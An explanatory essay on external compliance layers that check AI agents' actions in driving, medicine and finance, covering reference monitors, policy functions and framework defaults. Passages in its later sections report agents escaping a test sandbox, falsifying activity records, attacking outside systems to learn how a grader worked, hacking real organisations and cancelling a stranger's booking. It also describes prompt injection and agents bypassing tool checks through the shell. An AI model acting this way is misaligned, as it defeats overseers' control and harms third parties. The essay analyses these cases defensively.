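# Safety-compliance layers for AI agents in driving, medicine and finance

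## What AI agents do in driving, medicine and finance

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself, step by step. A chatbot that only explains a shop's refund policy is not an agent, but it would become one if it were given access to the shop's payment system and told to settle a customer's complaint. Companies now run agents that drive taxis, answer hospital phone lines and research suspicious bank accounts. A wrong action in these fields can do harm that is hard or impossible to undo.

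### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It observes its surroundings, plans an action, carries it out, and observes again to find out what changed. In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn), though they add that a real system need not have five matching parts. Most new agents are built around a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Developers usually build the rest with an agent framework, which is software that supplies the loop, connections to outside tools, a memory and a way to trace what happened.

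*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses the example request "Can you help me transfer $100 to Bob?", where Bob is the sender's son. Suppose the agent has three functions available: one searches the list of payees, one reads the account balance and one sends money. The framework gives the language model the user's request and a description of each function. The model can only produce text, so it cannot move money itself. It first produces a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run an outside function, here the payee search with the name "Bob". The framework runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

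Suppose the payee list has two Bobs, the user's son and a colleague who joined last month. The model picks one, requests the balance, finds enough money, and then produces a third call to send 100 dollars to that Bob's payee number. The framework passes the call to the bank's payment system, which sends the money and returns a confirmation number as the next observation. The model then tells the user that the transfer is done.

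A compliance layer is software outside the agent that checks proposed actions against explicit rules. Here it runs in the short gap between the third call and the bank's execution of it. Checking this call is hard because it is equally well formed for either Bob. The function and amount are the same, and both payee numbers are valid, so the checker needs information about the payee that the call does not contain.

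The sequence of steps that an agent has taken so far on a task is its execution path. Wang and colleagues call it a trajectory and write it as

τ = ⟨s₀ –a₀→ s₁ –a₁→ … –aₙ₋₁→ sₙ⟩

where each *s* is a state (roughly, what the agent has to go on at that point) and each *a* is an action. A policy function Δ takes the user's instruction *u* and the current state and returns the next action, aᵢ = Δ(u, sᵢ). The action yields an observation ωᵢ, and a perception function Π turns the observation into the next state, sᵢ₊₁ = Π(ωᵢ). In the payment example a₀ is the payee search, a₁ the balance check and a₂ the transfer. If the model picks the wrong Bob after a₀, the balance check still goes through normally and the mistake has no outside effect until a₂. Qi and colleagues have this sort of thing in mind when they warn that a minor error early in a path can cascade into a high-impact action.

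An agent's observations also come from outside sources, some of them hostile. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose private data without the user clicking anything. Planted instructions of this kind can make a chatbot produce misleading text or make an agent with a payment function send money.

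### Why one successful run proves little

The policy Δ(u, sᵢ) can give different outputs for the same input, although the notation suggests an ordinary function with one output for each input. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word fragment, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. So the agent may respond to the same sentence by searching the payee list first on one run, checking the balance first on another, or stopping to ask which Bob the user means. Developers can switch off the random draw, but the agent's behavior can still vary. Balances and payee lists change between runs, tiny numerical differences in how servers process a request can change which of two almost equally likely fragments is chosen, and the supplier may replace the model with a newer version.

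Conventional software testing relies heavily on repeatability. A fixed program that rejects a negative amount today will reject it tomorrow, and a tester can test its branches one at a time. An agent with three plausible next steps at each of eight points can take 3⁸ = 6,561 paths through a task, and each test run covers one of them.

Testers can repeat the task and count the failures, but they need a lot of runs. After *n* independent runs without a failure, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%, which at 10,000 payments a day would mean 100 bad payments a day. Even that bound holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones and the model stays the same. A check on the action itself avoids part of this problem because every payment has to go through the same transfer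 function, whatever steps came before, provided the agent has no other way to move money.

### What "safety-critical" means

Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can injure or kill someone. Car brakes and drug pumps are safety-critical even if they rarely fail. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, points out that AI in the physical world has no refresh button. No one can take back a car's bad decision the way a chatbot user can reload the page after a bad answer.

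The label "safety-critical" fits particular uses better than whole fields. Changing a dose is nearly always safety-critical, while booking a routine check-up rarely is. Context also matters. Wang and colleagues mention an agent that adjusts medication doses automatically, which a hospital might forbid but a research laboratory might allow.

Financial risk control, the work of catching fraud, money laundering, sanctions breaches and dangerous losses, mostly fails the strict test because its failures cost money. People often group it with driving and medicine anyway, for decent practical reasons. A completed payment can be very hard to recover, and one faulty rule can affect thousands of accounts within minutes. Banks also have to be able to justify their decisions to supervisors afterwards, much as a carmaker or hospital does after an accident. Financial errors can also cause other kinds of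 harm, since someone with a frozen account may miss the rent. Still, it would be odd to demand the same error rate from financial systems as from driving and medical ones, because a bank can compensate a customer for a wrong transfer but no one can compensate a person who has died.

### Driving: a system built for one purpose

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver while it is active. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the best-known one. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo operated in 15 US cities in late October 2026. In February the company had reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas. California alone had nearly as many in September, with 1,528,823 driverless rides, or about 357,000 a week, according to a regulator's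 data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

A Waymo car also observes, plans and acts in a loop, but its parts are very different from the payment agent's. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model merges readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a picture of the objects around the car. A second component predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, or planned paths along the road. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies those plans.

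Waymo's cars also use a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini for scenes that ordinary driving data rarely cover. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes are clear, the model can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. It does not steer. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that such models reason well about a scene but are too slow for real-time control and, on their own, lack the necessary spatial understanding.

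Checking a purpose-built driving system is quite different from checking a general language-model agent. The driving system has essentially one kind of output, the motion of a vehicle, and engineers can describe the range of that output in advance. A general agent can do whatever its tools can do, and a developer may add a new tool in an afternoon. Timing also differs, because a refused payment stays unsent, while a car at motorway speed keeps moving whether or not its last plan passed the check. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, since Wang and colleagues wrote rules for both kinds of system in one small language. In that language, a detected red light can trigger a rule for a car, and an attempt to run code can trigger a rule for a programming agent.

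### Medicine: agents on the phone

The medical example is a general agent with a narrow job. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells Amazon Connect Health, whose voice agents take patients' calls. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that AWS extended the product in November so that a patient can book an appointment, request a prescription refill and ask about parking in one call. According to AWS, the agents give no clinical advice and transfer a call to staff when the concern is urgent or when the patient is frustrated or asks for a person.

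At UC San Diego Health, the product has cut about one minute from calls that average four minutes. AWS estimates that this saves roughly 630 staff hours a week, which implies some 38,000 calls a week. The savings came from patient verification, the step in which callers prove who they are. Temple Health in Philadelphia, which went live in June, also reports results for verification and is only now expanding into prescription management. The numbers are AWS's own, and we can learn little from them so far about how well the agents handle refills.

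Other deployments are closer to clinical judgement. Duke Cancer Institute is extending a voice agent on its nurse triage line, where nurses sort callers by urgency, to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, according to *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026). Whether this is an improvement depends on which calls no longer go straight to a nurse. A Utah pilot in which AI renews prescriptions is closer still to clinical judgement.

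### Finance: agents that investigate and agents that pay

Monitoring software at a bank flags customers and payments that look suspicious, and investigators then spend much of their time collecting information from separate systems. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, has given part of this work to agents, which it says halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The supplier, Verafin, names two agents at the bank, one for sanctions alerts and one for enhanced due diligence, the closer examination that banks give to higher-risk customers. Verafin also gives the 50% figure and says investigators can spend the freed time on analysis. The figure measures speed, not whether the bank now catches more or fewer criminals.

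When an AI agent spends a customer's money, the bank may not be able to tell who is making the payment. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports a warning from two industry leaders that banks did not design their fraud and identity controls for software that acts as the customer. A control that looks for an unfamiliar device or an unusual hour is of little use when a customer's authorised agent pays the bills from a data centre at three in the morning.

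### Who is responsible for what

All three fields involve the same five parties. The developer builds the system. The deployer decides whether to use it and for what purpose. The operator runs and monitors it day to day. The regulator sets and enforces the legal requirements. The affected person is anyone the system's actions can help or harm.

| Party | Waymo's taxis | Amazon's phone agents at UC San Diego Health | Verafin's agents at FNBO |
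|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Waymo | AWS | Verafin |
| Deployer | Waymo | UC San Diego Health | FNBO |
| Operator | Waymo's fleet staff | Hospital staff who take over calls | The bank's investigators |
| Regulator | California Public Utilities Commission, among others | US Department of Health and Human Services, for patient privacy | Federal banking supervisors |
| Affected person | Passengers and other road users | Patients | Account holders |

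Waymo fills the first three roles itself, so there is little doubt about whom to ask after a crash. Its regulators vary from place to place, and many countries outside the United States apply UN driving regulations. Responsibility is less clear in the hospital case. If a phone agent mishandles a refill request, the fault may lie with AWS's software, the hospital's decision to let the agent take such requests, or a staff member who missed a transferred call. Another company may also be involved, since agent developers often rent the language model from someone else.

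People affected by these agents often have no say in what the agents do. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they now drive in California. On those miles, everyone at risk is outside the car and did not choose to use it. A bank customer may not even find out they were investigated, because US law forbids a bank from telling customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity.

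## What a compliance layer is

A bank that wants to keep its agent from paying the wrong Bob might begin with a rule: hold any payment over 50 dollars to someone the customer has never paid before, until the customer confirms it. On paper the rule stops nothing. To check each proposed action against rules like this one, enforce the result and record it, a compliance layer needs six parts:

1. Explicit rules, worded so exactly that two people applying them to the same payment reach the same answer.
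2. Adequate observation. The layer needs the facts that the rules mention, here the customer's payment history, and it should get them from the bank's ledger, not from the agent.
3. A decision point that no action can avoid. If the agent has a second way to send money, the check on the first is worth little.
4. A fallback, which is what the system does instead when the layer refuses an action or a component fails. Here the bank holds the payment and shows the customer the payee's full name.
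5. An audit record, which is stored evidence of what the agent saw, proposed and did, and of which version of which rule the layer applied.
6. Evidence that the layer itself works. The bank has to measure how often the layer lets through a payment that breaks the rule (a missed violation) and how often it stops one that the rule permits (a false block).

With all six parts in place, the layer holds the transfer to the colleague who joined last month because the payee is new. If the customer had once paid that colleague back for lunch, the payee would no longer be new, and the layer would let the money go to the wrong Bob even with every part working as designed.

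Some writers use "compliance" more broadly. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts ethical, legal and institutional governance as one layer of agent security. Only the software component can stop a payment, although laws and committees shape the rules.

### The reference monitor

The idea of a decision point that no action can avoid is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed that one of those people might be a hostile programmer, so he proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

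Anderson set three conditions. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check can make it approve anything. It must always be invoked, and any program exempt from it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know it works in every case.

Anderson then showed how a real system failed. Its Honeywell hardware checked that each user's program stayed inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it read or wrote data on a user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor didn't solve this, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. He also saw little chance of securing a system by adding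 protection after it was built, which is a problem for anyone who wants to add a checker to a finished agent.

Engineers later tried the same design for safety. In *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, Wika and Knight proposed verifying a small kernel that enforces the safety rules instead of a whole application. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) concluded that such a kernel can guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur, but this guarantee does not extend to faults of omission.

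Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break a rule. It proves that they can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", where some finite stretch of behavior is enough to establish a violation. Such a monitor can forbid a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has taken no forbidden step. It also can't enforce a time limit on a customer's wait, since time keeps passing after the program halts. Monitors that can also insert their own actions can enforce more. Even so, a layer on a hospital phone line can block a bad refill request far more easily than it can make the agent notice that a caller has chest pain.

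### Which conditions an agent's checker can meet

For a general agent, the hardest condition to meet is that the check must always run, because the agent can act in so many ways. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that the access checks were built into individual tools. When the file tool refused to write a file, the agent could still write it through the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

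Developers who try to close every route around the check also miss some. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that has the check built into its core. Its author first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through a check, then withdrew the claim after a new count found 59 paths, 43 of them checked. Agents can also escape through an approved route. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount how OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test through the service that installed software packages, which had limited internet access for that purpose.

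Protection from tampering depends on what the agent can do. An agent with three banking tools cannot rewrite a checker that runs on another machine under separate credentials. An agent that writes and runs code may be able to, especially if the check is part of its own program. The layer's observations need the same protection as its rules. In the OpenAI incident, according to Lu and Bengio, agents worked out how to make an activity record show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. A layer that relied on those records would have approved the wrong commands.

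A checker with simple rules can be small enough to verify. For example, comparing an amount with a limit takes a few lines of code. A checker that uses a second language model to judge whether an action seems acceptable is too large to verify, since nobody can analyse a large model completely. A narrow payment agent that can move money only through one bank interface can come close to meeting all three conditions. A coding agent with an open shell can do so only if its operator first confines it to an environment where the layer controls every connection to the outside.

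### A rule as a function of what came before

Anderson's monitor looked up each request in a list. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, put a function in place of the list. For each rule *j*, the organisation writes a policy

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity, along with registered details such as its purpose and owner. *Pᵢ* is the partial path, meaning the steps completed so far, and *s\** is the action that the agent proposes next. *Σ* is the organisational state, a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains. The output is the probability that carrying out *s\** would violate rule *j*. The function must be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same number and an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

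The clearest example is an information barrier. A financial firm's advisers know about deals that are not yet public, and its traders must not learn about them. The firm runs one agent for the advisers and another for the traders. If the advisory agent proposes to read the file on a pending takeover, the policy returns 0 because reading it is part of that agent's job. The agent reads the file, and the layer records in *Σ* that this agent has handled data from the advisory side.

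Next, the advisory agent proposes to hand a subtask to the trading agent, perhaps to fetch the target company's price history. The advisory agent has permission to delegate tasks, and the request would be harmless in other circumstances. Here the policy returns 1, because *Σ* contains the advisory tag and *s\** involves the trading side. Ordinary access control would return 0 for both steps, because it uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. Neither step breaks a rule by itself, so a check can stop the second only if it has a record of the first.

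This works only if someone has labelled the takeover file correctly and the layer has updated *Σ* in time. Kaptein and colleagues concede that in the implementation they describe, *Σ* can lag when many agents act at once, so the layer may miss a violation. The second step is also hard to define. Schneider had used a similar two-step rule, "no Send after FileRead", and warned that the rule's author must identify every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system.

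Several policies can apply to one action. Kaptein and colleagues combine them into a single score,

vᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

which they describe as the probability that the action violates at least one policy. The layer then lets the action pass, steers it (for instance by asking a person) or blocks it, depending on the score. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so an action that no single policy would stop may end up blocked. The formula also assumes that the policies are independent. If all ten react to the same fact, the layer counts one worry ten times.

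An organisation can eliminate violations by blocking every task, but then its agents are useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore aim to get the most useful work from all the agents while keeping the expected number of violations under a fixed limit. This requires accurate probabilities, so about 70% of the paths that a policy scores at 0.7 should be violations. Checking this takes a large set of recorded paths that people have labelled as violations or not, and no set that large exists. Probabilities matter less in practice than in the formal definition, because six of the paper's eight example policies return only 0 or 1.

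The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Two of its three authors, Kaptein and Khan, work for Kyvvu, whose product is the paper's example implementation. The argument about paths holds regardless of who makes it, but the claim that checking each step adds only modest delay needs measurements. The paper distinguishes enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the check, from voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the checker and could skip the call. Kyvvu's agents call the engine before each step, which counts as enforcement only if something stops an agent that doesn't call.

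### What other safeguards can and cannot enforce

Most organisations that run agents already have several safeguards, and each does something useful.

| Safeguard | What it achieves | What it cannot enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Makes bad proposals rarer wherever the model runs | Any rule on a particular occasion |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Makes bad proposals rarer in one product | Any rule, if the model misreads or ignores the instruction |
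| Access control | Removes a whole type of action | Rules about the order or combination of permitted actions |
| Content filter | Stops a message that contains, say, an identity number | Rules about where the agent obtained the content |
| After-the-fact monitoring | Finds violations so that people can repair the damage | Any rule in time to prevent the action |
| Human approval | Stops a particular action that a person rejects | Rules about earlier steps that the person was never shown |

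Training and prompts change what the model is likely to propose, while the other safeguards act on the proposal or its results. A system prompt rule such as "never email customer data without approval" enters the model as text, along with the user's request and any tool outputs. Li and colleagues judge that rules written this way meet none of Anderson's three conditions. In Kaptein and colleagues' terms, a prompt is not a policy function, because nothing evaluates the action before it runs.

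Access control is real enforcement because an agent without permission to send email can't send it through that system, even if someone has manipulated the agent. But an agent whose work requires permission to both read the customer database and send email can use those permissions to leak the database.

A compliance layer works by runtime enforcement, meaning that it allows, changes or blocks an action while the system is running and before the action takes effect. The rule language of Wang and colleagues is one working example. Monitoring after the fact is sometimes the only choice, such as when an outside supplier runs the agent and provides only logs. Human approval is better seen as one of the layer's possible responses than as an alternative to it, since something has to decide which of a thousand actions a person should review.

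### Compliance and safety can come apart

An action can follow a safety rule and still be dangerous. *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control* (Ammann, 1994) describes a safety unit that sits outside the lights' main controller and forces the junction into flashing mode if something goes wrong. Among other things, the unit checks that at least 2.6 seconds pass between the end of one green light and the start of a green for crossing traffic. The same minimum has to serve every junction. Suppose an engineer calculates that a wide junction needs six seconds, but a controller fault cuts the delay to five. The safety unit accepts this, and cars may still be in the junction when the crossing traffic sets off.

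In the opposite case, which the engineer Chris Gerdes considers in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an automated car crosses a double yellow line, with no oncoming traffic, to avoid hitting a bicycle. Gerdes holds that the car may have violated the traffic code but has not broken the law, because avoiding a collision is a legitimate reason to depart from the code. A checker with the plain rule "never cross a double yellow line" would refuse the manoeuvre, a false block that could kill someone.

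*Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) finds that such conflicts arise only in exceptional scenarios, and that a car can usually obey the traffic code, keep people safe and get its passengers where they are going at the same time. The rule's author can add an exception for those scenarios, but then the checker has to establish that a collision is imminent and the other lane is clear, which is much harder than detecting a painted line. Adding rules can therefore make a system less safe if the layer lacks the information to apply them well.

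### The argument for an external layer

The case for putting the check outside the agent rests on five premises:

1. No one can list in advance every path an agent may take.
2. Some single actions cause harm that no one can undo, so discovering them afterwards is too late.
3. Text from outside can change what the model proposes, which makes an instruction in the same stream of text a weak last barrier.
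4. Some rules depend on earlier steps or on facts that the agent does not have.
5. An agent may be able to skip or alter a check that runs inside it, and outsiders cannot test or update such a check independently.

If all five premises hold, an organisation that must prevent certain actions needs a check that runs outside the agent, before the action, with access to the agent's earlier steps and to shared records. The premise about earlier steps is the most secure. It is close to a point of logic, because a check that never receives those steps cannot respond to differences in them. The premise about outside text could weaken as models get better at resisting planted instructions. The premise about skipping checks is strong for agents that run code and weaker for a phone agent with a few tools.

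The sixth premise the argument needs, which its supporters often leave unstated, is that people can write rules whose false blocks do less harm than the violations they prevent. This is plausible for bank transfers, since a false block usually delays the customer by a minute, but much less obvious for a car in the middle of a manoeuvre.

### Does a well-aligned model need one?

One might reply that the money would be better spent on the model, since a well-aligned model, one that reliably acts as its developers and users intend, would not try to leak the takeover file. Lu and Bengio report an episode that partly supports this. Agents using several of Anthropic's Claude models were told during cybersecurity exercises that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected, and the agents broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one incident,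 an older model carried on after recognising that its target was probably real. In another, a newer model recognised the same thing and stopped.

Better models do help, but an organisation would have been relying on which model happened to be running that day. A working barrier between the test machines and the internet would have protected all three victims from either model. Even a perfectly aligned agent can pick the wrong Bob if it lacks the facts to tell which one is meant. A bank also has to show its supervisor that certain payments cannot happen, and it cannot do that with clean test runs.

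Lu and Bengio want safeguards at several levels. They would start with a more trustworthy model, then add independent checks, software that controls the agent's tools and permissions, monitoring that the agent cannot detect or influence, and records of all of this. They sort the failures in recent incidents into failures of the model and failures of the system around it, though some are both. In one incident, an Australian asked a personal agent to move him up a gym-class waiting list. The agent found that the booking system did not check who owned a reservation, so it cancelled the reservation of the person at the front, and could not restore it afterwards. The model chose a method its user had never asked for, but an ownership check would have stopped it. Bengio has an interest here because he designed Scientist AI, a supervisory model that the paper recommends as one of the components,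 but the gym case doesn't depend on it.

The objection does expose a limit of the layer. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around the checks, which in March 2026 they called reasonable for current agents. The OpenAI incident that Lu and Bengio describe makes that assumption hard to defend. Those agents had found a shortcut to the test answers, wrongly believed that an automated grader would inspect their activity records and reject them, and attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Agents that do this to get past an imaginary check could also look for sequences in which every step passes a real check. A fixed set of rules is not enough against such agents without a better model.

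### Does an outside checker have enough context?

A separate layer usually has less information than the agent about what the user wants. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes its own monitor, argues that whether an action is authorised often depends on where the agent's information came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on the user's intent, which nobody can fully specify beforehand. A monitor that can only allow or block actions must therefore lean towards refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through.

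*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a layer that combines fixed rules for plainly forbidden actions with a language model that assesses ambiguous ones. The language model can take more context into account, but it can also misjudge, and people can no longer verify the whole checker. The framework has no empirical evaluation, so it is unknown whether the added context outweighs these drawbacks.

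Ammann's traffic-light example offers a more modest answer. The outer unit misses the shortened delay because it holds only the general minimum, so Ammann adds a second checker inside the controller, which has the figures for that junction. He keeps the outer unit because it can detect a short circuit that lights two conflicting greens even when the controller's commands are correct. The bank can similarly give its layer the payment history and, where the history does not settle the matter, have it ask the customer which Bob they meant. The objection is strongest against rules that depend on intent or clinical judgement, and weak against rules about recorded facts, such as whether this customer has paid this account before.

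## Why agent frameworks put user experience and efficiency first

A bank needs a way to pause a payment while it asks the customer which Bob they meant, and to resume it when the answer arrives. Its developers will look first in their agent framework. A common complaint is that frameworks offer little support for this because their makers put user experience and efficiency first.

Critics claim that makers build and sell agent frameworks on ease of use, task success, speed and cost, that compliance functions come late, stay optional or fall to the deployer, and that incentives explain both. The marketing is easy to document, but the evidence on compliance functions is mixed, and the evidence about motives is mostly indirect.

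### What vendors advertise

In September 2026 OpenAI launched a hosted service for building agents. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), promises that a developer's program can create a production-ready agent with a single request. One customer reports that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and that delays fell to a quarter of their previous length. Another now sets up agents in hours. The post describes sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can run code, but does not mention approval steps or rules about what an agent may do.

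A launch post describes the features a vendor expects to sell, and the product may have others. OpenAI discussed security at greater length in an earlier post, from April, about its Agents SDK, a software kit for developers who run agents themselves. *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) advises developers to assume that attackers will plant instructions and try to extract data, and to keep passwords out of the environment where the agent's code runs. The customer quoted in the post, the US health insurer Oscar Health, praises the SDK for correctly finding where each patient visit begins and ends in long records. Task success and safety overlap in such a case, because an agent that misreads a record fails at its task and could also endanger the patient.

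### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a public database that covers many more companies. It includes 30 of 95 candidate agent products, all from prominent companies or with many users, among them ChatGPT Agent, Salesforce's Agentforce and Perplexity's browser Comet. Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, from price to emergency stops, using only public information as of 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but fewer than a quarter responded and only four sent substantive comments.

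Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%). So these companies do document their products, but most of the missing information is about safety.

Nine of the 30 products had scores on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an agent can do. Only four had a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. One of the paper's case studies counts only two. The distinction between agent and model matters because a model that is harmless when it can only search for payees can be dangerous when it can also transfer money. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts the four out of the 13 most autonomous products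 instead of all 30. That gives a higher proportion, but those 13 also act with the least supervision.

A bank or hospital would probably build its agent on an enterprise platform, where the gap was widest. Enterprise products had no information in 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. Platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offered guardrails (automatic checks on an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls) as optional modules. HubSpot's platform was stricter in requiring approval for actions by default, but agents triggered by events such as a database change could run without it.

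The Index can't settle the claim about frameworks because it covers only general-purpose products that work off the shelf. That excludes frameworks such as LangChain, as well as Waymo's driving system and Verafin's sanctions agent. An empty entry means only that the researchers found no information, since they recorded confirmed absences separately. They ran no tests of their own, and a company may test thoroughly without publishing the results. The Index is therefore much better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they build.

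### What four frameworks do by default

The frameworks' own documentation is more direct evidence. OpenAI, LangChain, Microsoft and Anthropic all let a developer put a check before a tool call. The frameworks differ in what happens by default.

| Framework | A risky tool call with nothing configured | Controls a developer can add | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs | Guardrails (March 2025); approval per tool (Python, about February 2026); sandbox (April 2026) | On by default |
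| LangChain | Runs | Approval for listed tools (version 1.0, October 2025); approval that depends on the call's details (version 1.3.3) | Optional separate service |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Runs | Approval per tool (October 2025 at the earliest); separate policy engine (April 2026) | On by default, without message contents |
| Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK | Refused (version 2.1.302 of Claude Code onward) | Hooks; allow, ask and deny rules; a call back to the developer's own program | A developer's hook can log each call |

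The complaint about lateness is only partly true of OpenAI's SDK. The SDK dates from March 2025, when Release Alert's *openai/openai-agents-python* lists an early version, and it had guardrails and tracing from the start. OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK* confirms that tracing is on unless a developer turns it off. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils Responses API, open source Agents SDK* presented tracing as a tool for debugging and improving performance, which is a different purpose from keeping evidence for an auditor. Human approval of tool calls reached the Python version about eleven months after launch, in the release that *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0* describes. The TypeScript version had it earlier.

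According to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, the same Python release changed the SDK's default behavior so that when certain tools fail, it can pass the error to the model instead of stopping the run. This is sensible for a shopping assistant, but if the failed tool is a bank's sanctions search, the model has to interpret the missing result unless the developer restores the old behavior.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that in a chain of agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that gives the final answer. A developer who wants to check every payment has to attach the check to the payment tool. Guardrails can also run alongside the agent to save time, but the agent may then start work before the check finishes. OpenAI advises against this when starting early is too risky. Codex, OpenAI's coding product, has an automatic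 reviewer for proposed actions, but applications that other developers build with the SDK do not inherit it.

LangChain once showed developers how to write an approval step by hand. Since version 1.0 it has supplied a ready-made component, *humanInTheLoopMiddleware*, which pauses the run when the model calls a tool the developer has listed. If someone adds a tool later and forgets to list it, that tool runs without review.

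LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* contains two warnings about using such a component safely. Suppose a developer requires approval only when the payee is new. LangChain checks that condition again after the reviewer answers. If another payment to the same person has gone through in the meantime, the payee is no longer new, so the held payment runs even if the reviewer rejected it. LangChain therefore tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call. The second warning is that if several answers are sent together and one is invalid, the tools for the others can run while still appearing to wait. Answering again runs them a second time, so a bank could send the same mistaken payment twice.

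Developers using Microsoft's framework decide which tools need human approval. In Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, one sample switches approval off "for sample brevity", with a comment that production code should require it. The sample is harmless because its tool only reports the weather, but developers copy samples. The framework records traces by default but leaves out prompts and tool arguments, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework*, a guide by Openlayer, which makes monitoring software. This protects privacy, but it also means the default trace of a transfer lacks the amount and the payee.

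The clearest counterexample is the Claude Agent SDK. According to Anthropic's documentation, its default mode refuses any tool call that needs approval unless a rule, a hook or the developer's own program approves it. Some calls, such as reading files in the agent's working folder, never need approval. A hook is a function that the developer writes and the framework runs before each tool call. A hook's refusal holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts, and when several hooks disagree, a refusal overrides an approval. The rules have a gap much like the one Li and colleagues found in coding agents. A rule against writing to a folder of secrets stops the agent's file tools and common shell commands, but a script that the agent runs can still write there. Anthropic refers developers who need to block such writes to a sandbox that the operating system enforces.

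Compliance functions are therefore optional in three of these four frameworks, but only some of them were added late. Smaller frameworks also mostly make approval opt-in. Strands Agents supplies a handler that developers attach to an agent, and Agno's *Add approval gates to multi-agent team workflows* (2026) extended approvals from single agents to teams in April 2026.

### Who pays, who is harmed and what gets measured

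Defaults may be permissive because the people who choose a framework are rarely the people its agents can harm. A developer trying out a framework notices every approval prompt that interrupts the demonstration, while a patient whose prescription refill later goes wrong had no part in the choice. Pricing may also favor permissive defaults. OpenAI charges for the tokens (word fragments) and tools that agents use and adds no fee for the Agents API, so its revenue grows with the work agents do, and an agent waiting for approval uses no tokens. Vendors therefore have a motive to set permissive defaults, but no document shows that a vendor did so for this reason.

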